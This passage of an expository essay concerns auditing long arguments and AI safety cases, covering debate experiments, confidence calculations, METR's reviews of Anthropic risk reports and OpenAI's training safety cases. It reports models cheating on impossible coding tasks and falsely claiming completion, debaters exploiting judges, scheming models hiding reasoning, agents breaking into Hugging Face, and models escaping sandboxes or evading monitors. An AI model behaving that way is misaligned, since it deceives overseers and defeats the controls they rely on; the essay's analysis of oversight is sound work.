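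There is no such saving when a conclusion needs every subclaim to be true. For the tree with five subclaims per claim and four levels, Bob's chance is 1 in 625, the same as picking an end point blindly. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better. If a checker has to be right at least 90 percent of the time, it must put at least

(1 − 2 × 0.1) × 5⁴ = 500

of the 625 end points to the human judge. This is true even if the checker can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help.

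The proof assumes that an auditor can ask for human judgments but can't inspect how they are made. Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid the limit because the rules for checking a formal proof are fully known, so a program can encode them. The theorem also covers the worst case, in which nothing suggests that one end point is more likely to be false than another. An auditor of a real report usually has some idea which claims are more likely to be false, since an author's synthesis of several sources is more likely to be wrong than a date. But if an argument has hundreds of critical steps and the auditor has no reason to suspect one more than another, they will have to check most of them.

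### Experiments with human and model judges

These theorems assume that the judge decides simple claims correctly. In experiments, whether debate helps real judges depends on what they can read. Michael et al. (2023) and Khan et al. (2024) tested debates about a long passage that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate helped more than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in the consultancies with human participants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

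Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage. Some of the benefit therefore came from the debaters finding the right evidence. Finding evidence could still be useful to an auditor who doesn't want to read a long document, but it is different from helping the auditor reason about it.

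More recent experiments have mostly used shorter material. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development that few people know well. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words. They could read the whole debate, and it was not based on a longer text.

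Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it at about 50 percent. The accuracy after debate is not much better than guessing between two statements, but the judges had started below that level. When several people's votes were weighted and combined, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although the fall may have been due to chance.

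An earlier experiment found a smaller gain from a higher starting point. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 by about 7 points, to 70.1 percent. Models playing people with various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent.

Elasky and colleagues tested model judges that could read both the full problem and a proposed solution, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed each solution, and in the debates another copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with it. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's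 objections instead of summarising them. The first critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. If this applies to reports, an auditor could ask one capable model for its strongest objection and then check that objection against the relevant pages.

Collaboration may bring out such objections better than competition. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a protocol in which two strong models work together to resolve their disagreement. With weak models as judges, the collaborative protocol did better than debate in 10 of 12 conditions.

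Persuasive style is another difficulty. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges, and points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Training could make this better or worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate made models less likely to exploit weaknesses in how another model graded their mathematics. But Carro and colleagues mention another experiment with mathematical problems in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

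Literature reviews are closer to the reports an auditor would have to check. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared a Qwen model's judgments of such reviews with those of experts, without any debate. The model's scores for whether a review covered the expected papers correlated moderately with the experts' scores (0.55). It had more trouble judging whether claims had support, and often couldn't distinguish good analysis from plausible but wrong statements. The experts ranked human-written reviews first, but the model rated them 310 for overall usefulness and rated GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490.

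A more direct test for long arguments would use reports that each contain one planted fault in how distant pages relate to each other. One model would defend each report and another would criticise it. Some judges would see only the debate, some only the report, and others both. Comparing their verdicts would show whether the critic could replace a full reading. The pages the critic cited would show whether it had found the planted fault or only sounded convincing.

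## Safety cases and the confidence placed in their conclusions

A safety case should come with its claim tree already drawn, whereas anyone who wants to judge the town report step by step has to draw the tree first. According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), engineers have used safety cases for more than fifty years to get dangerous systems certified. AI developers have now begun to write them about their models.

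A safety case can be very long even when its argument is organized as a tree. Yu and colleagues mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases for AI, expects that a full one could easily be hundreds of pages long. An executive deciding whether to release a model probably won't read all of it, but will want to know how much confidence to place in the claim at the top.

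### A small case about cyberattacks

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of a safety case about criminals misusing a model, using invented details. The top claim is that deploying the system doesn't pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it, that the system wouldn't make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

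Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that don't exist yet. The case therefore supports the second subclaim partly by arguing that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and shut the system down in time. One branch claims that doing both would take at most seven days.

| Part of the branch | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developer detects a new type of attack and takes the system offline within 7 days |
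| Subclaim 1 | Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day |
| Subclaim 2 | Staff update the safety case within 5 days of detection |
| Subclaim 3 | Staff take the system offline within 1 day of the top claim becoming false |
| Warrant | These activities follow one another without delay |
| Evidence for subclaim 3 | A successful test of the emergency shutdown |
| Warrant for that evidence | The test was representative of real conditions |
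| Defeater | Evidence that staff won't follow the shutdown protocol under pressure |

The other two subclaims also have their own evidence and warrants. In a separate branch, the claim that seven days is fast enough rests on evidence that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection. That step also requires the warrant that past attacks are a good guide to attacks made with AI.

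Writing down the warrants makes the weak points easier to see. For example, the three time limits add up to exactly seven days, so if the people who detect an attack take a weekend to tell the people who update the safety case, all three subclaims can be true while the claim above them is false. With every warrant stated, each deductive step needs only the two rules from the earlier proof about the town, so a reviewer can check the logic quickly and spend the rest of the time on the warrants and the evidence.

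Barrett and colleagues warn that this method can miss two kinds of bad reasoning. An argument may be circular, for example if it cites a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lacked the ability being tested. It may also use a word in two senses. If "uplift" has a stricter meaning at the top of the tree than lower down, every step can look sound to a judge who sees only that step.

### Defeaters

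A *defeater* is a specific doubt that, if it holds, undermines a step or the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, which could all apply to the shutdown test:

- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. In a real incident last year, staff took three days to shut the system down.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. Nobody recorded when the test began.
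- An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. Staff knew about the test a week in advance.

In the town report, the census table provides a rebutting defeater for the claim that the factory's closure emptied the town.

Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. In this method, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, until someone refutes the defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt. A single open question about the shutdown test therefore leaves the top claim unsupported. This rule is useful to an auditor because looking for open defeaters takes much less time than reading the case.

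The rule only works if somebody has looked hard for defeaters, and the people who build a safety case usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that the team first criticise its own argument, then have it criticised by colleagues who didn't work on it, and finally by outsiders. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution partly cancel out. In one of their examples, external reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it might launch inadvertently. Someone involved in the review partly credited the outsiders' mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

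Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk from the doubts that remain after all this. This is difficult in the cyber example. If monitoring might miss a new kind of attack for several days, the developer has to estimate how much harm the attack would do in that time. But the case relied on monitoring because nobody could foresee what such attacks would be like. Barrett and colleagues have no complete solution, but suggest developers could put more emphasis on being able to withstand and recover from harm they didn't predict.

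### Calculating confidence in the top claim

Assurance 2.0 also has two ways to calculate confidence in a claim from confidence in its parts. Suppose that claim *C* follows from a warrant *W* and subclaims *S*₁ to *Sₙ* together. If the parts are independent, the *product method* gives

P(*C*) = P(*W*) × P(*S*₁) × … × P(*Sₙ*)

The *sum-of-doubts method* treats the doubt about each part as 1 minus the confidence in it, and subtracts all the doubts from 1:

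P(*C*) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(*W*)) + (1 − P(*S*₁)) + … + (1 − P(*Sₙ*))]

The sum of doubts doesn't require independence, although Barrett and colleagues describe both methods as assuming it. It uses the rule mentioned earlier for the paradox of the preface, that the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The result is a lower limit on confidence, and it is exact only if no two parts can fail together.

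The seven-day branch has seven components: three links from evidence to a subclaim and four warrants. Barrett and colleagues first tried moderate numbers, assigning the three subclaims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in light of their evidence. When they also included doubts about the warrants, the product method gave the seven-day claim a confidence of only 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

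They then asked how sure the developer would have to be of each of the seven components to be 95 percent sure of the claim. If the confidence *p* is the same for all seven, the product method requires *p*⁷ = 0.95 and the sum of doubts requires 7*p* − 6 = 0.95. Both give *p* ≈ 99.3 percent.

A whole safety case has many more components. The table extends the calculation to larger cases in which every component is necessary.

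| Components | Overall confidence at 99.3% each (product) | Overall confidence at 99.3% each (sum of doubts) | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 50 | 70% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 25% | 0% | 99.97% |

Probably no one could be 99.9 percent sure that a shutdown test was representative of a real emergency. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3 percent confidence to be extremely difficult to reach for judgements like this. To make the estimates less subjective, they tried a version of the Delphi method, which collects structured estimates from a panel of experts, and used language models as the experts. The advantage is that others can repeat the procedure, but it could still give a wrong estimate every time. If the panel were made up of copies of one model, they would all have the same blind spots.

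The arithmetic also gives more thorough safety cases lower totals. A developer who writes down the assumption that staff will follow the protocol under pressure adds a component with some doubt attached, and so gets a lower total than one who relies on the same assumption without stating it. Bloomfield and Rushby allow people to raise the total by hand to compensate, but this brings back the subjectivity that the numbers were supposed to reduce.

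The calculation measures how well this argument supports the claim. As with the town report, that is separate from whether the claim is true, so a low result also doesn't mean that the system is dangerous. If monitoring took two days but the shutdown was immediate, for example, subclaim 1 would be false but the seven-day claim could still be true.

### Support that fails together

A safety case can offer several lines of support, any one of which would be enough. One might be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and another that safeguards would stop anyone from using it. If a developer is 90 percent sure of each and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one holds is 99 percent. If the two always fail together, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 90 percent.

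| What the case needs | Errors independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both lines | 81% | 90% |
| Either line | 99% | 90% |

When two lines of evidence share errors, a safety case that needs both deserves more confidence than if their errors were independent, while a case that uses one as a backup for the other deserves less. An executive who learns only that the two are "each 90 percent reliable" therefore can't tell how strong the case is.

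Lines of evidence are usually neither fully independent nor fully dependent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an assumption behind all the lines is false, in which case they all fail. Each line can also fail separately, which brings its overall reliability down to 90 percent. The chance that at least one line holds is then about 94.7 percent with two lines and about 95 percent with ten. Someone who treated the ten lines as independent would calculate a one in ten billion chance that they all fail. The true chance is about one in twenty, and adding more lines won't reduce it, because none of them tests the shared assumption.

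Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, *E*₂, adds to the first, *E*₁:

P(*C* | *E*₁ ∧ *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C* ∧ *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

A second successful test raises confidence in a claim most when success is much more likely if the claim is true than it is overall. Suppose a developer is 60 percent sure of a claim after one successful test. A nearly identical second test might have a 95 percent chance of success overall and a 97 percent chance if the claim is true, so passing it raises confidence only to 61 percent. A very different test might have a 60 percent chance of success overall and a 90 percent chance if the claim is true, so passing it raises confidence to 90 percent. An auditor can apply this reasoning without exact numbers by asking whether the second test could easily have failed once the first had succeeded.

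### Whether the numbers mean anything

Many engineers distrust such calculations altogether. Barrett and colleagues report that in 2017 Graydon and Holloway reviewed methods for quantifying confidence and concluded that these needed further validation before being used to approve critical systems. Proponents had mostly illustrated their methods with examples and rarely tested them with controlled experiments or historical cases. Some methods could also produce implausible results.

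Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 should escape this criticism because it applies numbers only to a case that reviewers have already judged valid and sound, and because its calculations are conservative.

The first reason is a good answer to the worry that a calculation can hide a broken argument behind a respectable percentage, but it doesn't supply the experiments that Graydon and Holloway found missing. The second reason helps only if the initial estimates are reasonable. If a developer is 99 percent sure of a claim that warrants 80 percent confidence, even a cautious method of combining the estimates may produce an overconfident total.

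Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the absolute values for higher-level claims mean little. They recommend using the numbers to compare, for example, which of two arguments is stronger or where more work would help most. That is a much weaker use than deciding whether confidence has reached 95 percent. Practitioners seem sceptical too. In interviews with 19 of them, cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

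Barrett and colleagues still found it worthwhile to make the estimates, because doing so can improve a safety case even when nobody should trust the total. For example, the 99.3 percent from the seven-day calculation is a good reason to doubt an executive summary that claims high confidence based on a long chain of judgements, even though the figure doesn't measure anything.

### Correct evidence and a misleading assessment

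Bowkis and colleagues apply the problem of shared errors to a plan in which AI agents gradually take over research on whether the next model is safe. Each generation of agents would help to produce an overall safety assessment of its successor. This is an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Their argument sets aside the possibility that the agents doing the research are themselves scheming, and goes roughly as follows:

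1. A good assessment has to be well calibrated as well as reassuring.
2. Researchers can't safely observe what a powerful model does when it could cause serious harm, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests. Somebody has to judge how much these reveal, and how the uncertainties in different studies are related.
3. Human judgement of such questions is systematically flawed. People will therefore make errors that reviewers don't notice, and so will agents trained on human judgements.
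4. Most sciences correct such errors when later results contradict them. In this case, the contradicting result could be a catastrophe.

An assessment can be convincing and badly wrong even if no one tried to deceive anyone. The error may be in a single study, or in how people combine studies that are each correct within their stated uncertainty.

The earlier example of ten papers that share an assumption contains an error of the second kind, and the calculation with ten lines of support shows how large such an error can be. The estimate that each paper has a 10 percent chance of being wrong can be accurate, while an assessment that treats the papers as independent is far too confident. Checking the papers one at a time wouldn't reveal the error.

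Checking pairs of papers for something in common may not be enough, because a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. For example, suppose three papers each have an even chance of being wrong, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Errors in any two of the papers are independent, but all three papers are wrong a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth of the time if all three were independent.

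Bowkis and colleagues have plausible reasons to think that all this is worse for AI research than for human research. Agents may share weights and training data, and they can produce so many papers that nobody can trace the connections. But the measurements Bowkis and colleagues cite mostly concern faults in single outputs. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such a task in 29 percent of samples. These figures are weak evidence of how often research papers by different agents fail for the same reason. A comparison of errors in human and AI studies of the same questions would be better evidence.

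The paper addresses several objections, including that science can survive a lot of bad judgement. Physicists, for example, believed for decades in an invisible medium that carried light, then abandoned the idea when experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but reply that physicists could safely be wrong in the meantime. They also concede that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models take obviously deceptive actions or state their intentions while reasoning. Their warning is mainly about more capable models, and nobody can yet test it on those.

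Another response is to base the assessment on a few decisive studies, which would leave fewer connections to trace. But if an agent chooses the studies, readers have to trust its judgement of which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a variation in which an agent carries out a small number of new studies designed to capture what a large body of work has shown. A second agent tries to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success measures how much the new studies preserve. This would greatly reduce the reading, but studies that preserve the original conclusions could also preserve a mistaken assumption behind them.

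Engineers already have tools for modelling known connections between claims, such as Bayesian belief networks. These diagrams record how the probability of each claim depends on the others, so they can represent two tests that rely on the same assumption. Prover-estimator debate can also represent such connections, but only among a few subclaims at a time. Neither method can account for a shared assumption that nobody has noticed. An auditor can at least ask what single mistake would make every finding in a group wrong, and whether any evidence in the case tests for that mistake.

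### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Much like a safety case, each report uses a list of subclaims to support a conclusion about safety. METR rated the claims on whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed with them.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's main concern | METR's view of the conclusion |
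|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Catastrophic sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | The models might hide misaligned reasoning or recognise tests | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Weak evidence about the model's alignment and the limits of its abilities | Agreed |
| May 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | The evidence doesn't adequately support the conclusion | Agreed, because of other evidence |

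According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted risk report, a draft of its own internal review, and sample data from its alignment tests. Anthropic also answered a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its judgement to depend on. One was that training hadn't penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning.

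In one of these answers, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This matters because a model trained under such pressure might learn to hide misaligned reasoning. Careful reading alone would not have revealed the mistake, because the necessary records were inside the company.

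METR could only partly check the answers. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's responses, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into different models.

METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* shows how much a reviewer's judgment of an argument can differ from their judgment of its conclusion. Its tables rate 15 claims. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight, but agreed or mostly agreed with 14. It was uncertain about the other, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Wherever METR rated the information provided, it found the information sufficient, so the problems were mostly in what Anthropic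 inferred from it.

In one Anthropic staff survey, for example, three of 16 participants first said that the model, given better tools, could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said it already could. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do this. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on the five, and that such a small survey wouldn't reliably detect new abilities. A fact-checker could confirm the final count of zero without discovering that anyone had changed their answer.

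METR also learned privately that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems. Correcting them would probably have made the model look less capable of hiding sabotage. But METR still became slightly more inclined to suspect undiscovered problems in the other experiments, which is a reasonable response to finding an error in a sample.

METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Anyone with the raw responses could have caught that mistake, but correcting it would hardly have improved the argument. METR thought the survey provided little evidence even when counted properly, because of its size, wording and coarse answer options. The argument also left out the possibility of a model speeding up research considerably before it could automate it fully.

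METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. In March, METR had similarly said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

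Weeks of uneventful use are a sensible reason to believe the conclusion, but this evidence comes too late for a decision about release, which a safety case has to support in advance. Relying on it is acceptable if the model turns out to be fairly harmless, but with a dangerous model it would be the unsafe experiment that Bowkis and colleagues say nobody can risk.

METR's reviews therefore fall between a check of Anthropic's argument and an independent assessment. In an independent assessment, METR would choose the questions and tests and collect the data itself. It had done some of this by measuring how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete and how often the model cheated. But much of its evidence about training and internal monitoring came from Anthropic, which knew whether it had left anything out.

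Under the March arrangement, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the entire review. METR hopes future arrangements will allow only redactions. This power seems to have had little effect. METR reworded one minor point to protect confidential information, and people would have noticed if no review appeared, because METR was allowed to say publicly that one was under way.

### Models as reviewers of safety cases

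External reviews like these require a lot of skilled work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already listed the capacity to review safety cases among the things developers and regulators would have to build. Yu and colleagues explain that reviewers often have to extract the argument from hundreds of pages, and that they know less about the system than its developers do. Some then resort to commenting on the presentation instead of the reasoning.

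Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review safety cases and similar arguments from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and used these to write prompts for four models. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found some real problems, but they also reported some that did not exist and made comments too general for a developer to use. The researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

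These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better. The measures would also need to change before anyone could rely on the result. Yu and colleagues scored the reviews on coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a review can be coherent and informative and still miss the one warrant that fails. A more revealing test would delete a warrant from a sound case, or make two lines of support depend on the same data, and count how often a model detected the flaw.

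Models are beginning to write parts of safety cases too. Yu and colleagues list earlier systems that draft the arguments, translate them into formal notation or suggest defeaters. Suggesting defeaters is probably the safest of these uses, because a person can easily discard a bad suggestion. A model that drafts the argument can leave out an assumption, and a similar model reviewing the draft may well miss the omission.

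### Safety cases for training runs

Safety cases have traditionally come at the end of development, shortly before a system goes into use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation earlier, before anyone continues a reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

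*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the arrangements for review. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The people running the training have to respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

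Much of this resembles Assurance 2.0. The dissent report is an organised search for defeaters, and the pause follows from the idea that a new defeater removes support from everything above it until someone has dealt with it. A veto also lets one reviewer with a serious doubt stop a run without putting a percentage on that doubt. But the dissenter and the senior leaders all work for OpenAI, so how far their outlook differs from the authors' will depend on whom the company appoints. The auditors matter most here, and their usefulness will depend on whether they can examine what the developer chose to leave out.

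The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. It also reports a recommendation to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Such records would give a safety case evidence that an auditor could trace.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had put safety cases into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes and says that a model needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage of development. The company relies on several layers of protection, including sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach and monitors that track what it does, so that if one layer fails, others can help.

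This is the "either line" row of the earlier table, and its value depends on how independently the layers fail. A model capable enough to escape a sandbox may also be better than others at evading a monitor. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the containment system repeatedly, which provides good evidence about that layer. To justify confidence in the combined layers, a safety case would also need tests in which the same model tries to defeat several of them at once.

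On 30 November OpenAI proposed requiring the whole industry to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could help decide when a developer must give others a safety case. Somebody would still have to judge whether the safety case was good enough, and that judgement would have much greater consequences under the proposal.

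## Reading the whole text or only a sample

Someone with two days to review a safety case of several hundred pages will probably check some of its steps and skip the rest. Sampling is good at finding a fault that recurs throughout a text but poor at finding one that occurs only once. Reading every page helps find a fault that occurs once only if the reader notices it, and experiments with planted errors show that readers often don't.

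### What a random sample finds

Suppose a report has 400 steps and each has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, independently of the others. If an auditor checks 40 steps at random and recognises every flaw among them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

Checking 40 of the 400 steps therefore gives the auditor an 87 percent chance of learning that the report contains errors. But if only one step is flawed and the conclusion depends on it, the chance of finding it is 10 percent. The auditor would have to check 380 steps to raise this to 95 percent.

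| Flawed steps among 400 | Chance of finding one in 40 steps | In 100 steps | In 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5 | 41% | 76% | 97% |
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% |

(The top row gives 88 percent instead of 87 because it assumes exactly 20 flawed steps.)

If all 40 sampled steps are sound, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 27 of the 400 steps are flawed. That helps someone who wants to borrow a few facts from the report, but a single flaw among the unchecked steps could still overturn the conclusion.

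Sampling is even less likely to catch a fault in how two statements relate than a fault in a single statement. If an auditor reads a random 40 of 400 statements, the chance that the sample includes both is (40/400) × (39/399), or about 1 percent, and the auditor must still think to compare them.

### Choosing steps by importance

An auditor can do much better with a map of the argument that marks the critical steps. Suppose the map marks 20 of the 400 steps, and the auditor checks all of these and 20 others at random. Let *q* be the probability that the one critical flaw is among the marked steps. The chance of finding it is

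*q* + (1 − *q*) × 20/380

| How good the map is | *q* | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 100% |
| Usually right | 0.9 | 91% |
| Right half the time | 0.5 | 53% |
| No better than marking steps at random | 0.05 | 10% |
| The flaw is always among the unmarked steps | 0 | 5% |

Checking 40 steps is nearly as useful as checking 400 if the map correctly shows which steps matter. But the 40 checks can be worse than a random sample if the map is wrong, for example because the author drew it and treated a weak step as a minor detail. The 20 random steps offer some protection because they also test the map. If one of them turns out to matter a great deal, the auditor should stop relying on the map.

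The table also assumes that the flawed step is on the list. A map that follows the prose, like the first blueprint of the town report, will leave out any requirement that the text never states, so an auditor choosing among the listed steps can't pick it. The historians in the Irving trial could limit their audit to a few episodes only because they knew which ones his argument depended on. Choosing steps by importance therefore saves work mainly for later readers, after someone has read the text closely enough to draw a reliable map.

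### How many planted errors human reviewers find

Medical journals have planted errors in papers to test how much careful readers notice. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that average significantly. According to *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer spotted more than five of the eight.

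A larger trial tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three papers, each containing nine major errors, to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and short training courses made only a slight difference.

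These averages may understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list six more. But that can't explain the results for reviewers who did not reject the papers. They reported fewer errors, and fewer than 40 percent of them mentioned the error that reviewers detected most often, biased randomisation (an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments).

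Using several readers should help. If each one independently finds 29 percent of the errors, as in the first *BMJ* paper, and all errors are equally easy to find, three readers will together find 64 percent and five will find 82. Real readers will do worse, since they tend to notice the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones. Schroter and colleagues warn editors especially about errors concerning the context of a study.

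Many of these errors could be found in one part of a paper. A study cited in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* included a fault more like the one in the town report. Reviewers read a made-up manuscript with deliberate errors, and 68 percent did not realise that its results failed to support its conclusions. Distance within the text probably makes such faults harder to notice. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research from the 1990s showing that people struggle to find contradictions in unfamiliar informative texts, particularly when the conflicting passages are far apart.

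### How far readers of whole reports agree

The planted errors had known answers, but an auditor of an ordinary report can compare their judgement only with those of other readers. ReportLogic, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues released in February 2026, measures how far such judgements agree. Its annotators all had at least a master's degree and experience judging analytical writing. They read two model-written reports on the same question and decided which had the better logic, or called it a tie, on each of eight qualities and overall. They did not check facts against outside sources.

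The researchers gave 200 pairs of reports to three annotators under three conditions: with no rubric, with fixed definitions of the eight qualities, and with a rubric that a model had written for each pair. The model-written rubrics included a question to answer, places to look, and examples of good and bad reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues measured agreement by Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

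κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the proportion of pairs of annotators who gave the same verdict. *P*ₑ is the proportion expected if the annotators had picked verdicts at random, using each verdict as often as the group did overall. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Condition | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 70.1% | 0.37 |
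| Fixed rubric | 78.7% | 0.67 |
| Rubric written for the pair | 81.7% | 0.71 |

Most of the improvement came from having any rubric. The rise in kappa also looks larger than the rise in agreement. Solving the kappa formula for *P*ₑ gives about 0.53 without a rubric and 0.37 with the tailored one. *P*ₑ was probably higher without a rubric because annotators used one verdict much more than the others. If *P*ₑ had stayed at 0.53, the final kappa would have been about 0.61.

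The annotators agreed reasonably well on seven of the eight qualities:

| Quality compared | Kappa, fixed rubric | Kappa, tailored rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Clear position that answers the question | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Sections that contribute to one argument | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Internal consistency | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Concepts introduced before they are used | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Connections between neighbouring passages | 0.64 | 0.68 |
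| Sufficient and relevant evidence | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Stated warrants and sound causal reasoning | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qualifications and counterarguments | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Internal consistency means that definitions, premises and figures are compatible throughout the report. It is the quality that most requires a reader to compare distant passages, which probably explains some of the low agreement. Kappa can also be low when one verdict is very common. If most pairs of reports contained no obvious contradiction, most verdicts would be ties, and annotators who nearly always agreed could still get a modest kappa.

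One of the reports divided Chinese households into nine strata. It put 1 percent of them in the second stratum, 10 percent in the third, 45 percent in the fourth and about 25 percent in the last four together. It put about 80 million households in the fifth, which is another 25 percent, because the report also said that 32 million households were 10 percent of the total. These shares add up to 106 percent, before counting the richest stratum. Each figure is plausible by itself, so a reader will find the problem only by converting them all to percentages and adding them up.

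ReportLogic can't show that a report is good enough to rely on, because the better of two reports may still have an unsupported conclusion. Agreement among annotators also doesn't show that they are right, since three annotators who follow one rubric may all miss a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

### Model judges of whole reports

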